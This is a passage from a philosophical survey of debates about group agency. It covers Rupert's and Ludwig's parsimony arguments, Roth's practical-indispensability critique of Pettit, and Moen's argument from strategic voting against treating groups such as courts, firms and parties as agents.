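Rupert proposes a test, which he calls "tweak-and-extend", for whether phenomena are of the same kind. Scientists often start with a simple model of one phenomenon and adapt it to others. For example, physicists can begin with an equation for an idealised pendulum, add a term for friction and another for an outside force, and use the resulting family of equations to describe many other systems. The family's success is good evidence that all these systems are harmonic oscillators. If scientists cannot adapt a model to a new phenomenon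 this way, they should provisionally treat the phenomenon as a different kind. Because a long enough series of small changes might connect almost any two models, Rupert adds that the part they share should contribute to the explanation each model gives.

He uses this demand against List, who argues that our best theories of firms attribute beliefs and desires to them, and that we should normally believe in what our best theories attribute. Rupert replies that the success of these theories would not show that a firm's "belief" is the same kind of state as a person's. List identifies a state by its role, and a human belief plays its role in a network that includes hope, fear, perception, memory and dreams. A firm choosing its best option in a market might resemble a person managing household finances. But full theories of the two would probably overlap very little, since groups do not, to use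 Rupert's examples, post dating profiles or put their offspring down for naps.

How much this matters depends on what a defender of group attitudes wants to claim. Rupert defines realism about group cognition as the view that many groups have cognitive states of the same relevant kind as people's, while List's definition of belief is deliberately minimal. Rupert also accepts that group states could be of great scientific interest and play an important explanatory role in social science even if they were not the same kind of state as human beliefs. Someone who only wanted to know whether a company's commitments explain its conduct could therefore agree with everything Rupert says about natural kinds.

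Rupert then tries to make the best case for a different kind of group cognition. Suppose social scientists found that an organisation had a lasting core of mechanisms, but that the measure described above did not capture how they worked together. A better measure, for any three mechanisms, was how much the contribution of one changed the probability that the other two would contribute. This would be a small change to the model of human cognition. Rupert says that, by the tweak-and-extend test, the organisation would have cognition, though of a different kind from ours.

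Rupert doubts that integration is enough to make a group cognitive, partly because almost any lasting system would satisfy some measure of integration. We could use such measures to describe biological or chemical systems that do not think at all. He is therefore inclined to regard integration as necessary for cognition but not sufficient. A fuller account might require representations, or genuine memories and perceptions, but he suspects that typical groups would then no longer qualify.

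Groups also tend to be inflexible. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. Human beings can switch between very different tasks, and this flexibility is one of the main things cognitive scientists try to explain. Rupert points out that a person is more flexible than any specialised mechanism in her brain, whereas a group is almost always less flexible than the people who act for it. He compares such groups to specialised AI systems like the chess computer Deep Blue.

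He admits that this asymmetry may not refute realism on its own. He also suggests that further research could support realism by showing that flexible behaviour is possible only in systems with the overlapping patterns of cooperation that his measure detects. Finding those patterns in a group would then be more significant than he has so far allowed.

Rupert's remaining doubt again concerns parsimony. He imagines an appeal court whose members all vote to uphold a conviction although none of them believes that the accused is guilty. We might say that the court believes the accused is guilty. But each judge "presumably" has some reason for her vote, such as respect for precedent, fear of a riot if the accused goes free, or support for a premise-based procedure. Rupert argues that once we include these reasons, we have all the representations we need to explain the ruling, and a belief of the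 court would only add one more. He also complains that List and Pettit often argue as though their opponents could cite only the judges' views about guilt, and not their attitudes to precedent and procedure. How to measure simplicity in such cases is disputed.

### Ludwig on solving problems together

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), Kirk Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion mainly by analysing what we mean when we say that a group did something. Cognition is *distributed*, in his sense, when people work together on a problem and each contributes knowledge or skill. In *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argue from studies of group memory and problem-solving that groups as well as individuals have certain cognitive capacities. Ludwig accepts that group minds are possible, but he denies that these examples give any reason to believe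 in them.

Ludwig begins with the sentence "We sang the national anthem". It could mean that each of us sang it separately, perhaps at an audition, so that for each of us there is an event of singing that he or she brought about. It could also mean that we sang it together, so that there is one event that each of us helped to bring about. In logical notation, the two readings differ only in whether "for each of us" comes before or after "there is an event". Neither reading mentions an additional singer. Ludwig extends this to tasks that nobody could do alone. If four people lift a piano or solve a crossword together, there is no fifth agent who does it.

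Theiner and his colleagues rely on the "social parity" principle that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in someone's head, we should also call it cognitive when a group carries it out. Ludwig criticises this principle at length. In one of the experiments they cite, people linked in a network each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. The groups usually succeeded, and were quicker when each person could see only her immediate neighbours. An individual would need planning and backtracking to solve such a problem, so the group might seem to be thinking too.

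Ludwig replies that the principle depends on what counts as the same process. If two processes are the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle is a crude behaviourism, because it ignores how a system produces its outputs. If the steps in between matter as well, we must already know whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head does not help us find out.

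Ludwig's analysis shows that we cannot infer a group mind from the fact that a group solved a problem, but it does not show that there is no group mind. For that, he needs the same claim about explanation as Rupert. He considers a team that assembles a radio, whose members remember different steps and know when to ask one another for help. He says that the members' skills, knowledge and effects on one another completely explain the result, so group-level cognitive processes are "explanatorily redundant".

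### Has anyone given a complete individual explanation?

Rupert words his version of this claim cautiously. He writes in 2014 that in everyday cases where we attribute cognitive states to groups, "there seems to be available" a complete causal explanation in terms of individuals and the physical things they handle. In a passage that Sprevak and Statham quote from the 2011 article, he also uses "seem" but extends the claim to all the relevant cases.

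The story of Sally describes the kinds of votes, conversations and actions that would lead to a job offer, but it is not itself such an explanation, because Rupert does not draw on the records of an actual appointment. Nor does he explain why the committee had a post to fill, which would presumably involve budgets, plans and decisions by many other people. Sally is also only one employee, whereas an intention to build an operating system, if it explained anything, would help to explain years of hiring. Rupert comes closest to explaining a group's behaviour from experimental data in a case of foraging animals. Sprevak and Statham's much longer account of the operating system is also an outline, and their only reason for supposing that a complete version exists is to compare its simplicity with that of a group-level explanation.

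Rupert's argument works better for small groups with explicit rules, such as the employee-owned firm that votes on its pay rise. List and Pettit say we would have little chance of influencing a group agent if we thought about it only in terms of individuals. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own book explains how to design such groups. If a group assigns each premise to a panel of experts, for instance, anyone who wants a different conclusion can try to persuade the panel that seems easiest to win over. He notes that the American lobbying industry depends on this kind of knowledge.

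Even here, the votes and the rule explain only how the group got from its members' judgments to its decision, not why the members voted as they did or accepted the rule. In the appeal court case, Rupert fills this gap by supposing that each judge had her reasons. That is reasonable, since people who vote usually have reasons, but it is an assumption about what an investigation would find.

Rupert's 2014 argument does not depend on a complete explanation of Sally's appointment, because its first premise puts the burden of proof on those who believe in group cognitive states, and gaps in what we know about the appointment are not evidence that Microsoft has a mind. But List thinks social scientists' best theories of firms have already met that burden. To answer him, Rupert has to maintain that a theory that attributes cognitive states only to individuals would do at least as well. He gives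 general reasons to prefer such a theory, but he does not compare how well it and an economist's model of the firm explain what firms do.

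## Whether participants need group attitudes even if scientists do not

Rupert and Ludwig ask what a scientist needs to explain a group's behaviour. The group's members, however, have to decide what to do, and much of what Pettit writes about group attitudes seems to concern that problem. Roth distinguishes explanatory from practical indispensability to find out which problem Pettit's argument is about. The distinction matters because the discursive dilemma, as Roth understands it, causes trouble for the practical version of the argument but not for the explanatory one.

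### The missing social theory

The explanatory version depends on a successful theory of social behaviour that requires group minds. Roth complains that Pettit never says which theory this is. List and Pettit come closest in their book, where they count commercial firms as agents. Roth observes that where one might expect them to cite economic research on firms, they turn to practical matters: if we think of a firm as an agent, we can resent it, protest to it or threaten it.

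Roth doubts that group minds are so common in social theory that nobody needs to defend them, because so much social theory is individualistic. He cites the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, who argued in 1957 that individualism produces more fruitful theories. Watkins thought that many large-scale events are side effects of individuals responding to their own situations. Theories like this offer an alternative to anyone who finds group minds incredible. Critics of functionalism, the theory of mind that List and Pettit rely on, have even used the implausibility of group psychology as a premise against it.

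The case for group minds might seem stronger if it starts from everyday talk about groups rather than from social science. Philosophers have had little success eliminating beliefs and desires from our account of people, so perhaps group beliefs will be equally hard to give up. Roth replies that giving up group minds would be much less drastic than giving up individual psychology.

This shows only that the explanatory argument is incomplete. List's appeal to economists' theories of firms would help complete it if no individualist theory did as well.

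### Why members need consistency

Pettit says groups with a purpose are "bound" to collectivise reason and under enormous pressure to do so. Roth suggests reading these remarks as describing a practical problem. Someone who wants her party to govern, and sees it promise both lower taxes and more spending of every kind, has to do something about it. She can recognise this without knowing any social science, and she would still have to act even if an economist produced an excellent individualist model of political parties. The practical version of the argument therefore seems to avoid the weakness of the explanatory one. Roth adds that it has its own risks, because people can deceive themselves about what they are doing.

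The need for consistency comes from having a purpose. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two regular programmes. A majority says yes, but a majority also opposes dropping each of the programmes. The viewers have no reason to worry about this inconsistency, since they only disagree with one another and it is the station that has to set the schedule. If they pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to resolve the inconsistency themselves.

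Pettit also argues that members cannot do without the word "we". Suppose the members of a group, S, know that S accepts one claim and accepts that this claim implies another. Knowing this about S doesn't by itself require them to do anything. They have to accept the implied claim or give up something they accepted earlier only when they add "and we are S". Pettit thinks the same is true of a person who knows what someone with her name believes but does not realise that she is that person.

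### The airport train

Roth tests the practical version with three colleagues who arrive in Chicago for a conference and have to decide whether to take the train from the airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. A thinks it is too slow, B thinks it is unsafe, and C thinks it is not scenic enough because it misses the view of Lake Michigan. Each objection has only one supporter, so the group accepts all three premises by majority vote and decides to take the train, although all three colleagues are against it. The votes have the same pattern as those on the pay rise in Pettit's employee-owned firm, but Roth is interested in what happens when the colleagues have to get on the train.

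When A gets on the train, he acts against his own judgment that it is too slow. C gives up a view that she intended to see. Roth concludes that achieving consistency in the group makes its members somewhat less rational. Even if A merely preferred a taxi and never intended to take one, so that he has no conflicting intentions, he still violates another norm, that we should intend to do what we judge best.

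This drawback does not weaken the explanatory version. A social scientist can accept that people are irresolute and give in to peer pressure, and her theory may be more realistic if it allows for this. But the practical version requires someone to see from their own point of view that the group must be consistent, and Roth asks who that could be.

The participant could be the group itself. Pettit writes that the party "cannot tolerate collective inconsistency", as though the party itself recognised the danger. But if we assume that the party has its own point of view, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

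The participant who needs group attitudes could instead be an individual member. That member has to be thinking rationally about the matter, since a need that arises only from bad reasoning is poor evidence of what exists. So A needs a good reason to get on the train. He might have one if, for example, he expected a reward for helping the group stick to its decisions and therefore intended to uphold whatever it decided. But then this intention explains why he gets on. The group's attitudes seemed so different from its members' only because we compared their views about the train and ignored the members' intention to follow the group's procedure. Roth calls the gap an "artifact of our restricted focus". Rupert makes a similar objection about the appeal court, where the judges have attitudes to precedent and procedure as well as to guilt.

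Pettit's account of how groups form adds to this difficulty. According to Townsend, Pettit explains a group's initial purpose as a *joint intention*, much like Bratman's shared intention. This explains why the members want to avoid inconsistency, and it does not assume that the group already has a mind. But the explanation relies entirely on what individuals intend.

Townsend also argues that members cannot jointly intend to collectivise reason, because doing so would require them to act as parts of the group's machinery and not as agents. This seems too strong. The three colleagues could agree at the airport to let their votes on the premises decide the conclusion, knowing that they might dislike it.

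### Reasoning from the group's standpoint

In a 2007 article that Roth quotes, Pettit says that members must be willing to put aside their own views, identify with the group, and reason from its "common centre". On this account, A would get on the train because he would ask what *we* should do, given what we have decided, rather than weigh his dislike of slow trains against his loyalty to his colleagues.

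Roth objects that Pettit gives no clear argument that it is rational for a member to think this way. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who is sympathetic to Pettit, suggests that each member has a reason to accept the group's conclusion, because the member can see that the group has goals and needs to be consistent to achieve them. She adds that the member has this reason only because the group has it. Roth asks why the member should care about the group's goals. If the member has a personal interest in them, the member's own attitudes again explain what he or she does.

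Pettit's best reply is probably to accept that A intends to uphold the group's decision, but deny that this makes the decision redundant. A's intention doesn't tell him to take the train until the group has decided to take it, so we have to mention the decision to explain why he isn't in a taxi. Pettit can also point out that he already counts members' dispositions to accept a procedure among the facts that determine a group's attitudes, so he never needed those attitudes to be independent of everything the members think. But the decision need not be an attitude of the group, since A could intend to do whatever the votes on safety, speed and scenery imply. The reply is more persuasive in the case of someone who joins an old organisation and follows its policy without knowing how anyone voted, though she too might just be following a document.

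Roth's own proposal is about how a member carries out a group's decision. If you decide on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, you don't normally ask yourself again on Saturday whether to go. You might reconsider if you broke your leg, but if you routinely reopened such questions, you never really intended to go. Suppose a group decides to do something and needs one member, Andre, to do it. Pettit holds that natural persons have priority over groups, so it is up to Andre whether to act for the group or for himself. Roth objects that this leaves open whether the group will act, so the group has not really formed an intention.

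Roth considers two ways to avoid this result. The first is that somebody else might step in if Andre refuses. But often nobody else can, and when somebody can, someone still has to find and instruct the replacement on the group's behalf, which raises the same problem again. The second is that the group might only have to predict correctly that its decision will lead someone to act. Roth answers that intending is more than predicting. Suppose a group wants its department chair to reconsider a hiring decision, and the person it chooses to tell her forgets. The group seems to have failed to carry out its intention, but on the predictive account it only made a false prediction. People who intend something also change their methods when their first attempt fails, whereas someone who has only made a prediction can just revise it.

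Roth suggests instead that members can *act directly* on a group's intention, much as people act on their own earlier decisions. If some graduate students agree that the director of their programme should hear about a problem, the student who goes to tell him can treat the matter as settled, without making a further decision about whether to act for the group. She may have to reconsider if she has conflicting plans, but she would also have to if two of her own plans conflicted.

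The practical argument can then start instead from the point of view of a member for whom the group's decisions bear directly on what she should do. A need not look irrational from this point of view, though he does when we consider his judgments apart from his participation in the group. Roth says that the group would need authority to settle what a member does, and that she would need to be entitled to rely on the reasoning behind its decision. He defends neither claim, and he says he is "not yet convinced" that groups have minds. His proposal does remove the separate intention to uphold the group's decision, which had seemed to be the whole explanation. But it describes how members treat the decision, and people can treat many things as settled without attributing a mind to them, as a tourist does when she follows the route in a guidebook without reconsidering it at every corner.

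Pettit could avoid Roth's objection by dropping the priority of natural persons. The philosopher Carol Rovane, who also believes in group agents, thinks realism about them is in serious tension with the individualism that Pettit and List retain. But Pettit defends the priority by pointing out that people generally choose which groups to join and leave, and that others call on a member by name to do what the group requires. Two people who cannot agree can toss a coin, but he thinks a natural person and a group could not compete in that way inside one head. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he still requires members to acquiesce intentionally in the group's guidance, though not always voluntarily.

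### Suppliers, critics and petitioners

Roth allows that the need for consistency might be visible from some other point of view, as long as Pettit can say whose it is. An obvious candidate is an outsider, such as a supplier who signs a contract with a company. She does not have to put aside her own judgments, so the difficulty about A's rationality does not arise for her. She wants a promise that will still be binding after the manager who signed it has left. A list of the present employees cannot give her that, so she needs the company to be a single party that has made the promise. Someone who petitions a company to change a policy, or blames it for breaking its word, also deals with it as a single party. For Pettit, a group counts as a person because it can avow judgments and others can hold it to them.

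The supplier has a good reason to treat the company as bound by its contract. But she needs a record of the agreement and a court that will enforce it, and she can have both whether or not the company believes anything. Moen accepts that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do, but denies that ascribing agency to them helps us explain or predict their behaviour. Arguing from a group's responsibilities to its agency also risks circularity. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit as starting from the existence of group agents and concluding that we ought to grant them legal rights and responsibilities. They could not then use those responsibilities to show that group agents exist.

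### From need to existence

Needing something to exist is not evidence that it does. A walker's need for a bridge, for example, gives her no reason to think there is one. But members who need their group's judgments to be consistent will often make them so, so we can expect some groups to be consistent. Pettit holds that a group that keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them has the functional marks of a mind. Rupert and Moen do not deny that such groups exist, but they think we can explain how the groups behave without anything beyond the members, so the practical argument depends on the explanatory one.

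The argument about "we" doesn't avoid this either, as Pettit makes clear. He holds that all the facts, stated in impersonal terms, fix every truth about what "we" think. A traveller may be unable to use a map without an arrow marked "you are here", but the arrow does not add a place to the map. Similarly, members may be unable to manage without "we" even if the word refers to nothing beyond themselves and their relations.

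Practical attitudes could also help determine whether a group is an agent. Townsend notes that some theorists think people become trustworthy partly because others trust them. He tentatively suggests that a group's status as a person likewise depends partly on recognition by others. If so, treating companies as agents could help to make them agents, much as people's shared beliefs keep a banknote valuable, but it would not be evidence that they were agents already.

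This is plausible for obligations. If courts and everyone else treat a company as owing money, it owes money. It is less plausible for beliefs and intentions, at least if these are states that cause behaviour. Outsiders' expectations affect what a company does, but they seem to do so by changing what its managers and staff think and do.

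## Whether the voting results show that members' attitudes are not enough

In the liability case, two of the three judges think the defendant should not have to pay, but the court rules that he must. This shows that a court's view on a question can differ from the view of most of its judges. List and Pettit conclude more broadly that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. To support that conclusion, they need some reason to think that the judges' other attitudes cannot explain the court's view.

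### What a group's belief depends on

Kurt Sylvan attacks this step in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, written for a symposium on List and Pettit's book. He reads them as observing that a group agent must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions. From this, on his reading, they infer that facts about the group do not readily reduce to facts about its members, and that the dependence is so holistic that nobody can predict the group's attitudes from facts about the members.

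Sylvan's first objection is that the argument is invalid, because "depend on" is ambiguous. He thinks the second observation is true on only one reading, and that on this reading it is irrelevant to reducibility. How a belief came about is different from what it consists in. A woman may believe that it rained because she believes the pavement is wet, but her belief about the rain does not consist in her belief about the pavement. Similarly, the court's finding of liability came about through votes on causation and duty, but it could still consist in something else, such as an attitude the judges take towards liability itself.

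The obvious difficulty is that two of the judges do not believe the defendant is liable. Sylvan replies that the attitude can be weaker than belief. People can easily accept something for a common purpose without believing it. A and B, for example, might accept for the purposes of the court's work that the defendant is liable, and treat the matter as closed, while privately thinking that he isn't. In the second stage of his argument, Sylvan sets out a simple theory of group belief that allows this. He says such theories are popular among philosophers who write about joint belief. He finds it striking that List and Pettit never discuss them, since such a theory would explain their own first observation.

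On such a theory the court has a belief, so Sylvan is not an eliminativist. But the belief is only a pattern of attitudes among the judges, all directed at the proposition the court believes. This version of redundant realism is harder to refute than Quinton's, on which a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. No employee of the firm that gives up its pay rise thinks the firm should do so, but all three might accept, as members of the firm, that it will.

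List and Pettit could appeal to the order of events. Pettit holds that the firm has its intention as soon as the votes on the premises are in, before any employee has responded to the result. If so, the intention cannot consist in the employees' acceptance of that result. A redundant realist might say that they accepted it in advance by agreeing to the procedure, but agreeing to accept whatever follows from the votes is not an attitude towards giving up the pay rise. The realist would do better to deny that the firm has an intention before its members go along with the result. If all three employees refused to recognise the vote, it would be odd to insist that the firm still intended to forgo the rise. We cannot determine from the votes alone which description of the firm is correct.

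In the third stage, Sylvan argues that the claim about prediction is either false or uncontroversial. One might think so because, in the liability case, the claim is uncontroversial if it means that we cannot predict the ruling from the judges' opinions about liability alone, but false if it means that we cannot predict it from all their opinions and the procedure.

### Whether a rule has to fix a group's intention

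Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts more of List and Pettit's argument than Sylvan does but draws a different conclusion from it. He agrees that, given the voting results, the group intentions people talk about cannot all be rational and also all follow from the members' attitudes by a rule such as majority. List and Pettit hold that these intentions are all rational and conclude that some do not follow by a rule. Flanagan points out that this requires an unstated premise, that we can identify a group's intention even when no rule determines it. If we can't, the same results show that some group intentions are not rational.

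He argues against the unstated premise from how we learn what others intend. A prime minister knows her own intentions in a way that nobody else does, and she can tell her spokesman what they are without either of them knowing anything about her neurons. Even if a company had some private access to its own attitudes, it could not tell its spokesman about them, because only its members can speak. He therefore has to work out the company's intention from its members' attitudes. He can do this from their votes only if he also knows which patterns of votes are enough for which decisions, and to know this is to know a rule.

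Flanagan concludes that group agency is "not wholly rational", meaning that a group's intention need not fit the group's beliefs about the reasons for it. He finds support in the way people talk about courts. If most of the judges vote for a result, we say that the court decided on it, even when the majority views in their published opinions are inconsistent with it. His example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), a US Supreme Court case in which Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan thinks groups must still meet a lower standard of rationality. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, we hesitate to say that the group intends any of them.

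A court that uses the premise-based procedure looks like a counterexample. Its ruling follows from the votes by a rule and is consistent with its findings on causation and duty. Flanagan replies that the rule guarantees consistency but not rationality, because a rational agent who notices a contradiction reflects on which judgment to give up, whereas the rule settles this beforehand. List and Pettit describe a procedure that allows reflection, in which members take a provisional vote, check for contradictions, and then vote on how to remove any they find. Flanagan answers that this procedure is also a rule, that courts do not use it, and that majorities might cycle among the options when there are three or more ways to remove a contradiction.

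List and Pettit can reasonably object to how Flanagan sets up the choice. They say that premise-based procedures make a group behave like an agent driven by reasons, so they do not share his stricter standard of rationality. Nor do they treat every attitude that follows from a rule as reducible, since the ruling in the liability case, one of their main examples, follows from a rule they state in full. They do say that a group's attitudes are on some matters "not a systematic function" of its members' attitudes, and Flanagan's argument works well against that claim if it means that no rule connects the two. His argument has much less force against the claim that the connection is too complicated for easy translation.

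### Two meanings of "little chance of tracking"

List and Pettit's best-known statement of the point raises the same uncertainty. They write that "we have little chance of tracking the dispositions of the group agent" if we think only about individuals. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, distinguish two possible meanings. The first is that we lack the time or investigative ability to track the group's dispositions this way. Alexander and Morley find this claim uninteresting because it concerns only a practical limit on what people can find out, and philosophers have never used "irreducible" to mean merely very hard to reduce. The second is that no description of the individuals, however long, could express what the group thinks.

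List and Pettit say that the autonomy they ascribe to groups is "epistemological rather than ontological", which seems to fit the practical reading better. Alexander and Morley think the impossibility theorem suggests the stronger reading, because it shows that no function of a certain kind exists. But the stronger reading follows from the theorem only if we assume that a reducible group must satisfy systematicity, which requires it to settle each proposition separately and in the same way. Systematicity would make a group's judgments easier to explain, but Alexander and Morley see no reason to think that they can't be explained without it. They point out that a person doesn't usually settle what to believe one proposition at a time either. She considers how a new claim fits with the rest of what she believes, which the philosopher W. V. Quine called her web of belief. If a group does something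 similar, that doesn't make its judgments impossible to explain.

They support this with a study of the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules for company accounts apply in over a hundred countries. Between 2009 and 2016, interviewers spoke to 21 people, fourteen of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. Alexander and Morley argue that the board broke every condition in the theorem, and that the beliefs and motives of individuals explain how:

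- *Universal domain:* Two people chose all fourteen original members, largely because they were of like mind, so many combinations of opinion could never arise.
- *Anonymity:* A forceful faction dominated the discussions. Some opponents, who were not native English speakers, had trouble making themselves heard, and some board members wrote passages that the board's procedures left to its technical staff.
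- *Collective rationality:* The board published standards that defined a liability in incompatible ways, which is unsurprising when people have to keep track of many pages of regulation.
- *Systematicity:* Members often compromised on what they thought was the best content for a standard in order to get that standard published. Occasionally the board also held back one standard to give another a better chance.

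The clearest failure of systematicity comes from the predecessor body. In 1995 it had to produce a set of core standards within three years, or the international organisation of stock-exchange regulators would not endorse any of them. Its board spent very little time on the content of a standard on financial instruments and approved a text it had copied almost word for word from its American counterpart. The members may have had strong opinions about what such a standard should contain, but they approved this one because they wanted their organisation to survive. No one could have predicted the vote from their opinions about accounting alone, but the deadline makes it easy to understand.

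This study goes further than Rupert's story about Sally because it concerns a real organisation and draws on interviews with people who took part in its work. But it covers only one organisation, and the researchers found some interviewees through recommendations from earlier ones. Alexander and Morley allow that individuals may not explain every group decision. They say that those who believe in irreducible groups now have to give an example of one.

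The explanation still mentions the group, since the members cared about what would happen to it, and a defender of group attitudes might point to this. But people can care about the survival of an organisation without supposing that it believes anything, just as they can care about the survival of a language.

### Judges who vote strategically

The accountants' bargains show that the members' votes will contradict one another in the way List and Pettit describe only if the members vote as they really think. The discursive dilemma takes such sincere voting for granted, but *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) argues that members often have good reason to vote otherwise.

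Suppose the court in the liability case uses the premise-based procedure, and judge A wants the defendant to win. She believes he caused the harm but had no duty of care. She sees that if everyone votes honestly, both premises will pass and the court will find him liable. She therefore votes against causation, while B and C vote honestly.

| | Believes he caused the harm? | Votes that he caused the harm? | Votes that he had a duty of care? |
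|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Causation now fails by two votes to one, and A gets the verdict she wanted. The court's judgments are consistent, so the procedure has no contradiction to resolve. But the court has found that the defendant did not cause the harm, although most of its judges believe that he did. Its "belief" about causation reflects A's aim, not the evidence. Someone who treated the court as a single agent weighing the evidence would therefore be unable to explain what had persuaded it.

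A does not risk a worse verdict by voting this way, because under this procedure an extra vote against a premise can never turn a ruling for the defendant into one against him. B could do the same by voting against the duty of care. In Moen's own example, a university committee decides whether to give a junior academic a permanent post. Both members who oppose the appointment misreport their views, and both premises fail.

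Moen says that a member like A has *outcome-oriented* preferences, because she cares most about the conclusion. A member with *reason-oriented* preferences cares most about the premises. He argues that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine what the group ends up thinking:

| | A and B care most about the premises | A and B care most about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | They vote honestly, and the defendant loses | They vote against premises they believe, and the defendant wins |
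| Conclusion-based procedure | They vote for liability against their own opinion, and the defendant loses | They vote honestly, and the defendant wins |

List and Pettit's case for group autonomy relies partly on the fact that different procedures can produce different group judgments from the same individual opinions. In Moen's table, changing the procedure does not change the verdict, because the judges adjust their votes to the procedure.

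One of the four results needs an additional assumption. When A votes for liability under the conclusion-based procedure, she gets the court to agree with her about causation but disagree with her about the duty of care, which she would do only if causation mattered more to her. Moen makes this assumption explicit in *Groups as fictional agents*, where each dissenter cares about the premise they accept. If A and B cared more about the premises they reject, they would have no reason to vote for liability, and the two procedures could again produce opposite verdicts even when members think strategically.

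### A party that denies what all its members believe

Strategic voting may also lead a group to adopt beliefs that nobody in it holds. Moen first made this argument in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), against a theory of agency associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards something when we assume that it believes what it ought to believe, given the evidence, and acts sensibly on its desires. As Moen presents the theory, something is an agent if taking this stance is the best way to predict and explain what it does. He reads List and Pettit as relying on this theory. They also describe the members of a group as its "eyes and ears", but members, unlike a person's eyes, have aims of their own that might lead them to deceive the group.

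In Moen's 2021 version, a political party with three members, A, B and C, will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that the cuts would not harm the economy, and that they would not intolerably infringe individual liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause global warming, but B thinks the cuts would harm the economy, and C thinks they would infringe liberty too much. If everyone voted honestly, each premise would pass by a majority, and the party would support a policy that B and C oppose. Since neither can be sure how the others will vote, B and C vote against all three premises to be safe. The party therefore denies that emissions cause global warming, although all three members believe they do.

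Moen argues that the intentional stance cannot explain this. When an agent has a false belief, we can normally say what went wrong, for example that the evidence was misleading or hard to collect. Here the evidence was plain, and every member had understood it. We find the explanation only when we stop treating the party as an agent and ask what B and C were trying to achieve.

### Replies to the argument from strategic voting

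List and Pettit know that members can vote strategically, but they think a group can be designed so that members do best by voting honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some voter will in some situation do better by misreporting her preferences. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected propositions. These opportunities for manipulation do no harm, however, if no member wants to use them. Judges who care about the premises have no reason to lie under the premise-based procedure, and judges who care only about the verdict have no reason to lie when they vote on it directly. A group that knows what its members care about could choose its procedure accordingly.

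Moen replies that the members' preferences would still determine the result. He adds that when members care about different propositions, every procedure that reliably rewards honesty is unacceptable because it either has a dictator or can overrule a unanimous group.

List and Pettit also suggest changing what the members want, by encouraging a culture in which people admire honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen thinks this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and received it for being honest. He doubts that they would receive it in cases like the party's, where most members are pleased with what the dishonest votes achieved. But he concedes that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it.

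This is a large concession because it makes the 2021 argument depend on how often people vote honestly, and we can't learn this from Moen's invented examples. Judges who have to publish their reasons may be worse off if they misreport their views, while members of a committee that votes in secret may not be. Rupert doesn't have to concede as much. He could explain an honest vote by the judges' opinions and their reasons for following the procedure, and he would still see no need to attribute a belief to the court.

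Moen (2023) extends his explanation to honest votes. If A votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, and so contributes to a verdict she rejects, he infers that she cared more about the premise than about the verdict. But this kind of explanation can fit any vote. Unless we have separate evidence of what A cared about, we are inferring her preferences from the vote they are supposed to explain. She might have voted honestly because she thought it was her duty as a judge. That would still explain her vote by an individual's attitudes, but it would not show that she was using her vote to control the court.

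Another reply is that individuals also believe things because it suits them. In his 2019 paper, Moen considers the example of Linda, who dismisses the evidence for climate change because she does not want to consume less. If Linda is still an agent, perhaps the party is too. Moen answers that Linda does not contain smaller agents who know the truth and conceal it from her. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people manage their own temptations and saw nothing philosophically profound in it.

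Moen is right that the two errors arise differently. But the intentional stance concerns what we can predict without knowing the internal workings, and Linda and the party look much the same from outside. We could predict the party's denial by supposing that it dislikes the policy and believes whatever suits it. In any case, Moen claims only that the intentional stance is less reliable with groups than with individuals, because groups have a source of false beliefs that individuals lack. How much less reliable it is varies from group to group, and his examples do not measure it.

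A third reply accepts Moen's account of how the court reached its finding, but holds that the finding can still explain later events. Knowing how a person came to hold a belief does not show that the belief has no effects. Lawyers in a later case might rely on the court's finding that the defendant did not cause the harm. If they know nothing of A's private opinion, that opinion cannot explain what they do. Moen accepts that explanations at different levels can complement each other, as Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson have argued, but he objects that the group-level explanation often leaves out the relevant information. That is true if we want to know why the court made its finding, but less obviously true if we want to know what happened next. An individualist can still say that the lawyers were responding to a document, and that we can explain why they read it without attributing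 a belief to the court.

### Group agents as useful fictions

Moen concludes that group agency is a fiction, though often a useful one. He accepts that the voting results refute the assumption that a group's attitudes are always a simple total of its members' attitudes. But he thinks a fictionalist can do without that assumption, and he defends all three views that Pettit rejects. Talk of a group's agency can serve as shorthand, give a collective decision legitimacy or help a theorist build a model, but Moen says that in each case the only real agents are individuals.

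Moen adds that whoever decides what a group votes on has a good deal of control over what it thinks. Given the judges' original opinions, an agenda-setter can get either ruling by choosing whether the court votes on liability alone or on causation and duty. She can also pick a ground for a conclusion that most members will reject. The majority judgments may then be consistent and still reflect her choice of questions. Moen allows that she might decline to use this power, perhaps because she thinks it wrong, but says that her decision would still affect the outcome.

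Moen's argument also challenges List and Pettit's claim that we cannot understand a group by looking only at its members, just as we cannot understand a person by looking only at her neurons. Moen replies that neurons are not strategic agents. A judge anticipates how her colleagues will vote and adjusts her own vote to get the result she prefers, so we have to attribute beliefs and aims to her to understand what she does. This is a reason to look at a group's members that does not apply to neurons, but it does not by itself show that we learn nothing more by looking at the group as well.

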